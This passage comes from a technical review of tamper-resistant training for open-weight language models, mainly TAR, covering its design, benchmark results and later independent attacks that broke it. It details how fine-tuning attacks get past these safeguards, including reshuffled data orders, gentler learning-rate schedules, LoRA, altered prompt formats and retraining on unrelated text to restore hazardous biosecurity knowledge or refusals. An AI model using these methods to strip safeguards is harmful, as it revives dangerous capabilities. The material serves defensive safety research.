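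Random mapping cut the model's WMDP biosecurity score from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning then raised it to 61.6% on average, so random mapping alone resisted fine-tuning about as poorly as other unlearning methods. The second stage is meant to keep the score low after fine-tuning.

### One outer step

The second stage repeats the same procedure 750 times. The defender picks one of six simulated attacks and runs it for $K = 64$ steps from the current weights $\theta$. For biosecurity, the six attacks combine three choices of training text with two learning rates. Two are collections of biology text, and the third starts with harmless text and switches to biology at a random point, on average about two thirds of the way through. Every simulated attack uses AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and updates all the weights.

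The defender measures the outer loss at every fourth set of attacked weights, always on the same batch of hazardous text, and averages the 16 gradients:

$$g_{\text{TR}} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_{4j}).$$

The batch comes from the 20% of the hazardous text that Tamirisa and colleagues kept out of the simulated attacks. They did this because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works less well when the inner and outer loops share data.

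The defender also computes the gradient of the retain loss, at the starting weights and on harmless text:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{init}}(x)\|^2\right].$$

The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. The second keeps its hidden states close to $h_{\text{init}}$, the hidden states that the model had just after random mapping. This gives the training much more detailed guidance than the next token alone, because the hidden state contains thousands of numbers for every token. Finally, the defender updates the starting weights:

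$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\lambda\, g_{\text{TR}} + \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security, and the outer learning rate $\eta$ is $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

### The attack as a fixed displacement

The gradient $g_{\text{TR}}$ contains no Hessians because TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. It writes the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a displacement,

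$$\theta_k = \theta + \delta_k,$$

and holds $\delta_k$ constant when differentiating. The gradient of the outer loss with respect to $\theta$ is then just $\nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_k)$, as in first-order MAML.

This shortcut is a straight-through estimator, a name taken from a technique for training networks that contain operations with no useful derivative. The backward pass treats such an operation as if it weren't there, and here the operation is the whole attack.

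In effect, the defender finds the small change that would make the attacked model more uncertain and applies it to the starting weights. Fine-tuning may undo this change, and the approximate gradient doesn't account for that. But the next outer step runs a new attack from the updated weights. If that attack removes the change, the outer loss stays high and the defender keeps adjusting the weights. Repeated attacks may therefore supply, by trial and error, some of the information in the missing Hessian terms. They can't do this for attacks longer than the simulated ones, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* derives a bound on the estimate's relative error that grows with the length of the test attack.

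### Why the outer loss is entropy

Henderson and colleagues had trained against simulated attacks by raising the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this too, clamping the cross-entropy so that it could not grow without limit. The training made the loss very high at the start of each simulated attack, but the attacker brought it down within a few steps and it stayed low afterwards.

They got much better results by maximising entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

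$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The outer loss is $-H$, averaged over the hazardous text. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\log 128{,}256$, or about 11.76. By the end of training, the simulated attacks left the model highly uncertain at every step from the first to the last.

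High entropy is harder to fake than high cross-entropy. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token has an enormous cross-entropy but an entropy close to zero. At maximum entropy, the correct token has a probability of only 1 in 128,256, so entropy and cross-entropy are both 11.76. If an attacker has raised the correct token's probability to one half, the entropy is at most about 6.6.

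Entropy also has a natural upper limit. Once the early steps of the attack reach it, the defender can raise the average only by making the model more uncertain at later steps. This can't be the full explanation, because the cross-entropy in the comparison had an upper limit as well. Another possible reason is the distinction Hong and colleagues draw between targeted and untargeted losses. Maximising entropy gives the model a definite output to learn, whereas maximising cross-entropy only makes the correct token unlikely.

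Even when the model's output is uniform, the attacker's training starts with a strong gradient at the output. By the slope formula given for SOPHON, the cross-entropy loss then has a slope of $-0.99999$ with respect to the correct token's logit, which is almost as steep as possible. Whatever slows the training must therefore lie deeper in the network, in how the logits respond to changes in the weights.

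In a longer test, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a TAR model for 1,000 steps on biosecurity text. The model remained close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, more than three times the length of the simulated attacks. Its cross-entropy loss then stopped falling and never went below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token. When they ran the same attack on a model protected with LLMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate attacks, the loss fell in under 20 steps to the range where the hazardous knowledge returns.

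### Fitting the training onto eight GPUs

Ideally, the defender would train against attacks of many lengths, but running a separate attack for each length would take far too long. TAR instead treats the weights at each step of a single 64-step attack as the result of a shorter attack, because the weights after 20 steps are exactly what a 20-step attack would have produced. These shorter attacks are not independent, but simulating them takes no extra computation. Measuring the outer loss only at every fourth step saves more time.

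Most implementations of first-order meta-learning for small models add up the outer losses from all the steps, then run a single backward pass. This requires keeping the intermediate values of every forward pass in memory, and usually each step's weights too. For 16 sets of weights at 16 GB each, the weights alone would take 256 GB. TAR gets the same total gradient by running a backward pass after each outer loss, adding the gradient to a running total and discarding the rest.

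The simulated attacker and the defender each need an optimiser that stores extra numbers for every weight. The attacker's optimiser restarts at every outer step. While the attack runs, TAR moves the defender's optimiser out of GPU memory and into the server's main memory. Standard software splits everything else across eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each.

The same arithmetic as for the exact gradient gives about 130 GB of GPU memory during an attack, not counting activations. The starting weights, attacked weights, attacker's gradient and running total take 16 GB each, and the attacker's two running averages together take 64 GB. The exact method would need 1.2 TB with one level of checkpoints.

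The approximation saves less computation than memory. If the defender runs one 64-step attack per outer step, 750 outer steps require 48,000 inner steps. Measuring the outer loss 16 times per attack adds 12,000 gradient computations, for a total of 60,000, or 80 per outer step. An exact outer update would take the equivalent of 200 to 250 ordinary training steps, about three times as much computation as TAR uses. TAR's total is still 120 times the number of gradient computations in a 500-step attack. Lengthening the simulated attack would increase the computation almost in proportion, and with $K = 1{,}000$ the same 750 outer steps would require 750,000 inner steps.

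### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 test attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other two, repeating each three times. Attacks lasted $T = 500$ steps by default. The table gives WMDP scores before and after these attacks, and the MMLU score on subjects unrelated to the blocked one. RMU is an unlearning method, published alongside WMDP, that disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous text.

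| Domain and model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
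| Cybersecurity, undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The average attack on TAR's biosecurity model recovered 22% of the undefended model's margin over guessing, compared with 88% for RMU. LLMU resisted the attacks slightly better than RMU, scoring 61.3% after them. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the TAR paper with Tamirisa, said in a talk that October that the method's success with large language models was "crazy and surprising to see".

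The results for two simpler baselines suggest that the simulated attacks account for most of TAR's tamper resistance. The first baseline maximises entropy on hazardous text, as TAR does, but only at the current weights, with no inner loop. Fine-tuning raised its biosecurity score to 65.8%. The second minimises $-\log(1 - p)$ for the correct token, which is essentially SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy without the simulated attacks. It scored 66.0% after fine-tuning.

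TAR reduces a model's ordinary ability by more than most developers would accept in a model they hoped people would use. The biosecurity model lost 12.6 percentage points on MMLU, or 30% of its margin over guessing, and the average loss across the three domains was 10.6 points.

Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR kept the model's accuracy near chance in nearly all the attacks, but its resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates absent from the simulated attacks. If nearly all the biosecurity attacks ended close to 25%, the few exceptions must have recovered a lot of knowledge to raise the average to 35.2%.

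Some of the 26 attacks were probably weak, too. Two trained only on harmless text. Four used Adadelta or gradient descent with momentum at learning rates of at most $4 \times 10^{-5}$, which suit Adam but are usually much too low for those two optimisers. TAR's resistance to Adadelta, which had eventually broken SOPHON, is therefore less reassuring than it may seem.

### Which parts matter

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested versions of the biosecurity model that lacked one of TAR's two stages or gave the outer loss less weight:

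| Version | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, $\lambda = 1$ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, $\lambda = 4$ (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping adds almost nothing to TAR's resistance, since the score after the attacks is about 35% with or without it. It helps by making the released model do badly on hazardous questions before anyone fine-tunes it. Oddly, the version without random mapping scored lower after the attacks (35.5%) than before them (47.3%), so attempts to recover hazardous knowledge on average destroyed some of what the model still had.

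The setting $\lambda = 1$ looks like a better trade-off than $\lambda = 4$. It lowers MMLU by 4.8 points instead of 12.6, and achieves about four fifths of the improvement over random mapping alone that $\lambda = 4$ does. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 lowered the score after the attacks by another 4.7 points. MMLU at $\lambda = 1$ is higher than with random mapping alone, perhaps because the retain loss had 750 more steps to repair the model.

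The length of the simulated attack also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models with simulated attacks of $K$ = 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps on biosecurity text that none of the simulated attacks had used. With a larger $K$, the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall, as expected from short-horizon bias. They describe this as an opportunity to increase robustness by using more compute, but they did not test simulations longer than 64 steps.

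The plateau is reliable for about 500 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that, beyond that point, the plateau's length depends on the order into which the attacker's software shuffles the data.

The choice of simulated attacks made an even bigger difference. An earlier version of TAR did not simulate attacks that combine harmless and hazardous text. In testing, such mixed attacks raised its biosecurity score to 58.7%, most of the way back to the undefended model's 70.5%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added 64-step mixed attacks to the simulation, the score after the same test attacks was only 29.7%. The average score across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. By their description, the mixed test attacks trained on the two kinds of text in the opposite order from the simulated ones,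 so the improvement extended to attacks that differed from those in the simulation.

They take this as evidence that a defender can patch weaknesses one at a time, which seems right as long as the defender finds them before release. But the result also shows how much weaker a defence can be against an attack that differs from the simulated ones mainly in its data mixture. An attacker works on the finished weights and can keep looking for weaknesses after the defender has stopped patching. The test attacks also weren't entirely independent of the defence, because Tamirisa and colleagues had added some of them after they broke intermediate versions of TAR.

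### MLAC and SOPHON at the same scale

Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and called the new versions MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR. "AR" stands for autoregressive, which describes models that generate text one token at a time.

MLAC-AR maximises the attacker's cross-entropy. Training diverged with every group of settings the researchers tried until they clamped the loss at 11.76, the value for a uniform guess. The clamped version blocked chemical knowledge fairly well, with a WMDP score of 33.6% after the attacks, but its biosecurity score rose to 50.6%. It also damaged the model more than TAR did, with MMLU scores between 36.0% and 49.1% across the three domains.

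Like the original SOPHON, SOPHON-AR alternates between suppression and repair and uses inverse cross-entropy. Despite a lot of tuning, it never produced a usable model. Its WMDP scores after the attacks were low, at 26.1% to 30.4%, but its MMLU scores were already only 23.3% to 27.2% before the attacks, about what guessing would give.

These comparisons favour TAR's outer loss, but TAR's developers made them and had to change both rival methods substantially. A method's failure to transfer from two-label classification or image models to a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is weak evidence of how well it does its original job.

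### Protecting refusals

Maximum entropy would be a poor goal for a model that is supposed to refuse harmful requests, because the model should still produce a coherent refusal after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore used a different outer loss, from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y_r$ and a harmful response $y_h$, the loss at the attacked weights is

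$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_k) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_k}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_k}(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probabilities under the original model. The loss falls when the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful response more strongly than the original did. The reference probabilities never change, so the defender can compute them once before training and does not need to keep a second model in memory.

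The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the attacker can make the harmful response much more likely without increasing the loss, provided the refusal becomes more likely by the same factor. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that this objective does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this.

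The simulated attacks fine-tuned the model for 64 steps on harmful responses from a public conversation dataset. After 100 outer steps, the attacked model preferred the refusal in nearly every pair throughout the simulated attack, so the defence almost fully met its own training objective.

TAR did much worse in the test attacks than in simulation. These attacks trained the model on a different dataset of 541 harmful conversations for ten passes, or roughly 170 to 340 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues then measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attempts to get round a model's refusals. The average success rate was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct after the same attacks. Three other defences had rates between 74.5% and 84.8%, although two of them started from different base models. The learning rates were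 within the range used in TAR's training, so the longer attacks and the new data are the most likely reasons for the gap between simulation and test.

The 8.6-point reduction is small given how much TAR worsened the model in other ways. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation that another language model grades out of 10, the score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR also made the released model easier to jailbreak without fine-tuning, raising the success rate of HarmBench prompts from 14.7% to 31.4%. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resisting jailbreaks before tampering was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a defence designed for that purpose.

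### Legitimate fine-tuning and broken models

People use open-weight models partly because they can adapt them. To check whether TAR allows this, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two protected models on economics texts. The biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the chemical security model's from 58.6% to 62.8%. Their scores on hazardous questions barely changed. The test covered one subject and used a learning rate one-tenth of the lowest in the simulated biosecurity attacks. Without figures for an undefended model, it also doesn't show how much of the usual benefit of fine-tuning remains.

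By contrast, when TAR keeps the WMDP score low during fine-tuning on hazardous text, the model's general ability also falls. In preliminary experiments with many of the other defences, the attack recovered the hazardous knowledge and general ability stayed high. The drop under TAR is unsurprising given its objective. The outer loss rewards uncertainty at the attacked weights, and the retain loss protects performance on ordinary text only at the starting weights, so training does not penalise a model whose general ability collapses under attack.

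Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for preserving the model's abilities. That is reasonable from the defender's side, and under the rule Hossain and colleagues use in *TamperBench*, an attack that damages the model this much would not count as a success.

The loss of general ability changes what the WMDP scores mean. A score near 25% after an attack may mean that the hazardous knowledge is hard to recover, or only that this attack broke the model. In the second case, someone may still be able to recover the knowledge by finding a way to fine-tune the model without breaking it. Zloczower and colleagues class TAR among the defences that try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, rather than those that let it learn and destroy its usefulness in the process. The loss of general ability suggests that TAR does some of both.

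Tamirisa and colleagues warn that legitimate users must keep material like the blocked text out of their training data, or the model may perform poorly. For the biosecurity model, the blocked text included ordinary passages that a language model had labelled as cell biology. A laboratory that fine-tuned the model on its own cell-biology papers could therefore cause the same collapse that an attacker would.

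## December 2024 to 2026: independent tests of TAR

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. That December, Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google showed that some attacks TAR had apparently withstood succeed if the attacker shuffles the training data and tries again. Tamirisa and colleagues then identified two faults in their original work and reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. In 2026, a much broader set of attacks showed that TAR does little to protect a model's refusals.

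### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues tested the biosecurity models that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, mainly a corrected one from October 2024. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which TAR's threat model covers, and ran each for 1,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues began with three attacks from the original paper, all of which train on the biology text that TAR is meant to block. In that paper, two of the attacks left the WMDP biosecurity score near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code, changing only the random order of the data. The highest score for each attack was above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but a single run gave little idea of how much the outcome could vary.

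An attacker can exploit this variation by running the attack several times and keeping the best model. If an attack works one time in five, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating every test attack and reporting the worst result for the defender.

They then changed other details of the attacks:

- **The training software.** Tamirisa and colleagues had written their own code for the test attacks. The same attacks were generally more reliable and more successful with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose software is common in this field.
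- **The learning-rate schedule.** One of the original attacks sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate more slowly at the start and lowered it gradually afterwards, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy consistently, with no noticeable increase in computation.
- **The weights that the attack updates.** Switching one attack from full fine-tuning to LoRA, with everything else unchanged, largely broke the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this weakness themselves.

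The LoRA result had little effect on the original average because only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. Twenty of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. For example, if 26 attacks had left the score at 28% and the two LoRA attacks had raised it to 65%, the average would have been 30.6%, close to the 31.3% in the first version of the TAR paper.

### Why a gentler start helps the attacker

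The schedule matters because it affects the first few steps of an attack. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model with the original settings, the gradients were extremely large at first and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which broke the model before it could relearn anything. With the gentler schedule, the early steps were much smaller, the jump largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

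The single-weight quadratic from the first section shows how this can work. If the curvature $h$ is so high that $\alpha h = 3$, the factor $1 - \alpha h$ is $-2$, so the weight overshoots and its distance from the minimum doubles at every step. Ten steps increase the distance about a thousandfold. If an attacker cuts the learning rate to a tenth, $\alpha h$ is 0.3 and the factor is 0.7, so the distance shrinks. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights change, and an attacker who uses a low learning rate to get through a sharply curved region may be able to raise it again afterwards.

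This kind of resistance is a plausible result of TAR's training. The outer loss rewards uncertainty after the attack, and training can produce that uncertainty by making the attack break the model. Such resistance also helps explain why general ability fell along with the WMDP score in the original tests, and suggests that at least some of the low scores came from broken models.

### Hidden knowledge

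Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the corrected model on the retain set, which contains none of the material TAR was meant to remove, and the model still recovered most of its biosecurity score. This run used nearly three times as much computation as the attack on biology text, but more computation cannot add facts that are missing from the data. The knowledge must have remained in the weights, as it does after the unlearning methods described earlier.

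Results from other subjects support this. With some settings and data orders, fine-tuning the biosecurity model on biology text also restored its scores on chemical security and cybersecurity. The model could hardly have learned cybersecurity from biology text, so the fine-tuning must have undone a more general suppression.

The first TAR model failed a simpler test that required no fine-tuning. It scored 24.0% on biosecurity in the standard prompt format, apparently no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, the model usually replied in free text instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o or human readers identify its chosen answer. The score was above 45% with either method. Without this step, scores still ranged from 24.0% to 39.8% across four prompt formats.

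The corrected model did not have this weakness. It scored between 24.3% and 28.1% in the same four formats, and reading its full replies did not raise the scores much. These results do not rule out other attacks that do not change the weights, and research in May 2026 found that TAR-trained models can also be compromised without fine-tuning.

### The cost to ordinary use

MMLU, the TAR paper's main measure of ordinary ability, understates the damage. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the two released biosecurity models. The last two rows show the share of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better.

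| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH, difficult reasoning | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

These figures are favourable to TAR because the experimenters tried two prompt formats for each test and reported the better result. The corrected model lost about 11 points on MMLU but almost 70 on school mathematics. MMLU only requires the model to give the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, whereas a mathematics problem requires it to write several coherent sentences. The TAR model often produced strings of unrelated words and code fragments instead. TAR's retain loss may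 have missed this problem because it is measured on existing text rather than on what the model writes.

The corrected model also had trouble with basic biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used an older language model, GPT-2, to score the answers by their perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4.

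Correcting the data probably caused the deterioration. The first model's retain set had mistakenly included biology text, so the retain loss would have helped preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Removing that text made the blocked knowledge harder to reach by changing the prompt, but also removed some protection for harmless biology knowledge.

RepNoise, the other defence Qi and colleagues tested, also failed under small changes to the attack. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the behaviour RepNoise was meant to block.

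### The corrections to TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data, and reproduced the effect. In the corrected version of their paper, they describe two faults in the original work.

One problem was that the retain set, a public collection of instructions and responses used to preserve ordinary abilities, contained a significant amount of the material TAR's developers were trying to block. One term of the outer loop's objective was therefore suppressing this knowledge while another preserved it. The developers cleaned the data and retrained the models with the same method and settings, after which changing the prompt format no longer revealed the knowledge.

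The other fault was in the software that loads training data. It replaced the experimenters' random seed with a default one, so attacks that should have used the data in different orders did not. The orderings in the test attacks were therefore a subset of those in the simulated attacks. TAR's training had in effect included the start of the attacks its developers later used to test it, so the original results are weaker evidence of how well it resists an attacker who shuffles the data differently.

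After fixing the loader, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orderings. The attacker's loss stayed on its high plateau for about 500 steps in all five runs, then varied much more. They report the same consistency up to 500 steps for nearly all their test attacks. The corrected version makes a correspondingly smaller claim:

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
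| Example of a reasonable attack | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Usual length of test attacks | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Number of test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| TAR, average biosecurity score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU, average biosecurity score after attack | 57.7% | 64.9% |

The new scores are averages over three data orderings. After the corrections, TAR's advantage over RMU grew slightly, from 26 points to 30. This supports the narrower claim that TAR resists short attacks much better than ordinary unlearning does. But because the test attacks were shorter, the corrected average is little evidence of how well TAR resists the 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues used to break the defence.

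A claim limited in this way can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe will resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They ask developers to state which changes to the weights a defence is supposed to withstand, and then to test it with attacks designed to defeat it. They also recommend trying several prompt formats and fine-tuning on unrelated data before concluding that a model has forgotten anything. They accept that TAR may make attacks harder in some cases.

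### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues tried a few alternatives to the original attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues instead automated the search for attack settings that work well against each model. They tested whether 21 open-weight models, including a TAR model released by the method's developers, would still refuse harmful requests after tampering.

The benchmark has nine kinds of attack. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, a translated dataset or one of three methods that teach the model to respond to jailbreak prompts. Two fine-tune it on harmless text, to represent users who damage a safeguard by accident. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt. The basic harmful fine-tuning attacks follow the design in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*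 (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), but use 1,350 examples instead of 64.

Hossain and colleagues ran the 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings for the next. It varied the learning rate and its schedule, the prompt format, the maximum length of the attack (from 16 to 1,024 steps), and the size of any LoRA correction. Only trials that preserved most of the model's ability counted.

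TAR reduced the worst score across all the attacks to 0.76, from 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This was the largest improvement among the five models with added defences, and CRL was the only other one to improve on the undefended model. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A different automated grader gave average scores after these attacks of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

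Some of this apparent resistance comes from the TAR model's lower ability. Before any attack, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing. The TAR model failed to give an answer letter as instructed in 22% of its responses, but allowing for this raised its score only to 24%. StrongREJECT gives lower marks to vague or unconvincing responses, so a less capable model can look safer without refusing more often. Hossain and colleagues saw this in very small models with no added defence. The TAR model's higher refusal rate suggests that part of its improvement is real, but a model this weak would be of little use.

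### Training new models with TAR

Hossain and colleagues also added TAR to their toolkit, copying the original code, so that they could apply it to other models. To check that it worked, they used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then ran the five attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to test refusals. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.717, compared with 0.760 without TAR.

This is a weak check, since an implementation that captures only part of TAR's effect could produce a difference of 0.043. But TAR's effect was also small in the original refusal tests, although Tamirisa and colleagues used a different benchmark.

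The full search for strong attacks gave similar results. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the base version of Llama-3-8B or on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues trained six other defences in this way. Four left the average within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other two severely damaged the Llama models' abilities, and harmful behaviour still largely returned after the attacks.

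They used each defence's default settings for these tests. Because those settings may not suit every model, they also searched for better ones for TAR, using a simplified version whose simulated attack lasts a single step. Against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, the search reduced the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, no version scored below 0.82 on any of the three models.

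These experiments provide more evidence about refusals than about TAR's main use. Keeping a model from explaining hazardous biology is a different problem from keeping it willing to refuse, and Tamirisa and colleagues had much stronger results on hazardous biology.

### Why the attacks succeeded

The failures could be due to faults in the original implementation, attacks of a different kind from the simulated ones, or attacks that last longer than the simulated ones. Some evidence supports each explanation, but for different failures.

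Implementation faults explain why changing the prompt format exposed the first model's knowledge, since cleaning the retain set and retraining removed the problem. They also help explain why the original tests missed the variation at 1,000 steps. They do not explain the variation itself, which Tamirisa and colleagues still found after fixing the data loader. They also do not explain why the gentler schedule and fine-tuning on the retain set succeeded, because Qi and colleagues used both against the corrected model.

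The schedule experiment is good evidence that TAR is vulnerable to kinds of attack it did not simulate during training. The two schedules used the same data, optimiser and number of steps, but one succeeded far more consistently. Their effects on the model diverged within the first few steps, long before the end of a 64-step simulation, so attack length cannot be the only reason for TAR's vulnerability. The LoRA comparison also supports this explanation, since TAR's simulated attacks always updated all the weights. Adding mixed data to the simulation had greatly improved resistance to mixed-data attacks, which suggests that adding LoRA and gentler schedules might help too.

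The best evidence on attack length comes from repeating a single attack with different data orderings. Qi and colleagues repeated biology attacks that used similar data and a similar optimiser to some of the simulated attacks, but lasted about 16 times as long. In the corrected tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the model consistently resisted such an attack for 500 steps, but its resistance was unreliable by 1,000. In their earlier comparison of simulations from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations also gave longer protection.

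It is less clear how much the kind of attack matters within the first 500 steps. Qi and colleagues ran all their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results with the gentler schedule do not directly contradict the corrected claim. Measuring the WMDP score after 500 steps of the same attack would settle the question for that schedule. There is already some evidence for LoRA, which Tamirisa and colleagues included in their corrected tests. Those tests usually lasted 500 steps and found that TAR's resistance varied.

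## September 2024 to 2026: one-step and learned attackers in place of long simulations

TAR needs about 80 gradient computations for every update to the starting weights, most of them for the 64 steps of the simulated attack. From September 2024, several groups tried to get similar resistance with a small fraction of that computation. Some cut the simulated attack to a single step, while others dropped the simulation and trained the model against something easier to compute.

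Researchers also disagreed about what should happen to a model under attack. Zloczower and colleagues call one aim "anchoring", or keeping the harmful loss high however the attacker trains. The other is "self-destruction", where the harmful loss may fall but general ability should collapse with it, leaving the attacker with a compliant model that can't produce anything useful. By these definitions MLAC is an anchoring method, even though Henderson and colleagues called their protected models self-destructing.

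| Method | Aim | Stand-in for the attack | Gradients per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Anchoring | 64 steps of fine-tuning | about 80 |
| Booster | Anchoring | One step of fixed length | 3 |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | One ordinary step | 3 |
| SEAM | Self-destruction | The angle between two gradients | 6 |
| AntiDote | Anchoring | A LoRA correction from a second network | about 3 |

Booster and CTRAP address a milder threat than the one described so far. A company fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload, some of which is harmful, but the company controls the learning rate and the number of steps. Both methods change only the starting weights, so they can also be applied to open-weight models, but their original tests used the weaker attacker.

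### Booster

Fine-tuning on harmful data makes the harmful loss fall quickly, while fine-tuning on a harmless task such as classifying film reviews leaves it almost unchanged. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, therefore penalise the fall itself. Let $g = \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta)$ be the harmful gradient and $\hat g = g/\|g\|$ the same gradient scaled to length 1. Booster minimises

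$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[L_{\text{att}}(\theta) - L_{\text{att}}(\theta - s\hat g)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on refusals of harmful requests and $s$ is the length of the simulated step. The bracket is the amount by which one step would reduce the harmful loss.

Each update uses three gradients: one of the alignment loss, one of the harmful loss at the current weights, and one of the harmful loss after the step. Booster combines them as

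$$\nabla L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta) - \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta - s\hat g)\big].$$

This ignores the way a change in $\theta$ would alter the direction of the simulated step, which is the first-order approximation again. Here the approximation loses very little. For a small step, the difference between the two harmful gradients is

$$\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta) - \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta - s\hat g) \approx s H \hat g,$$

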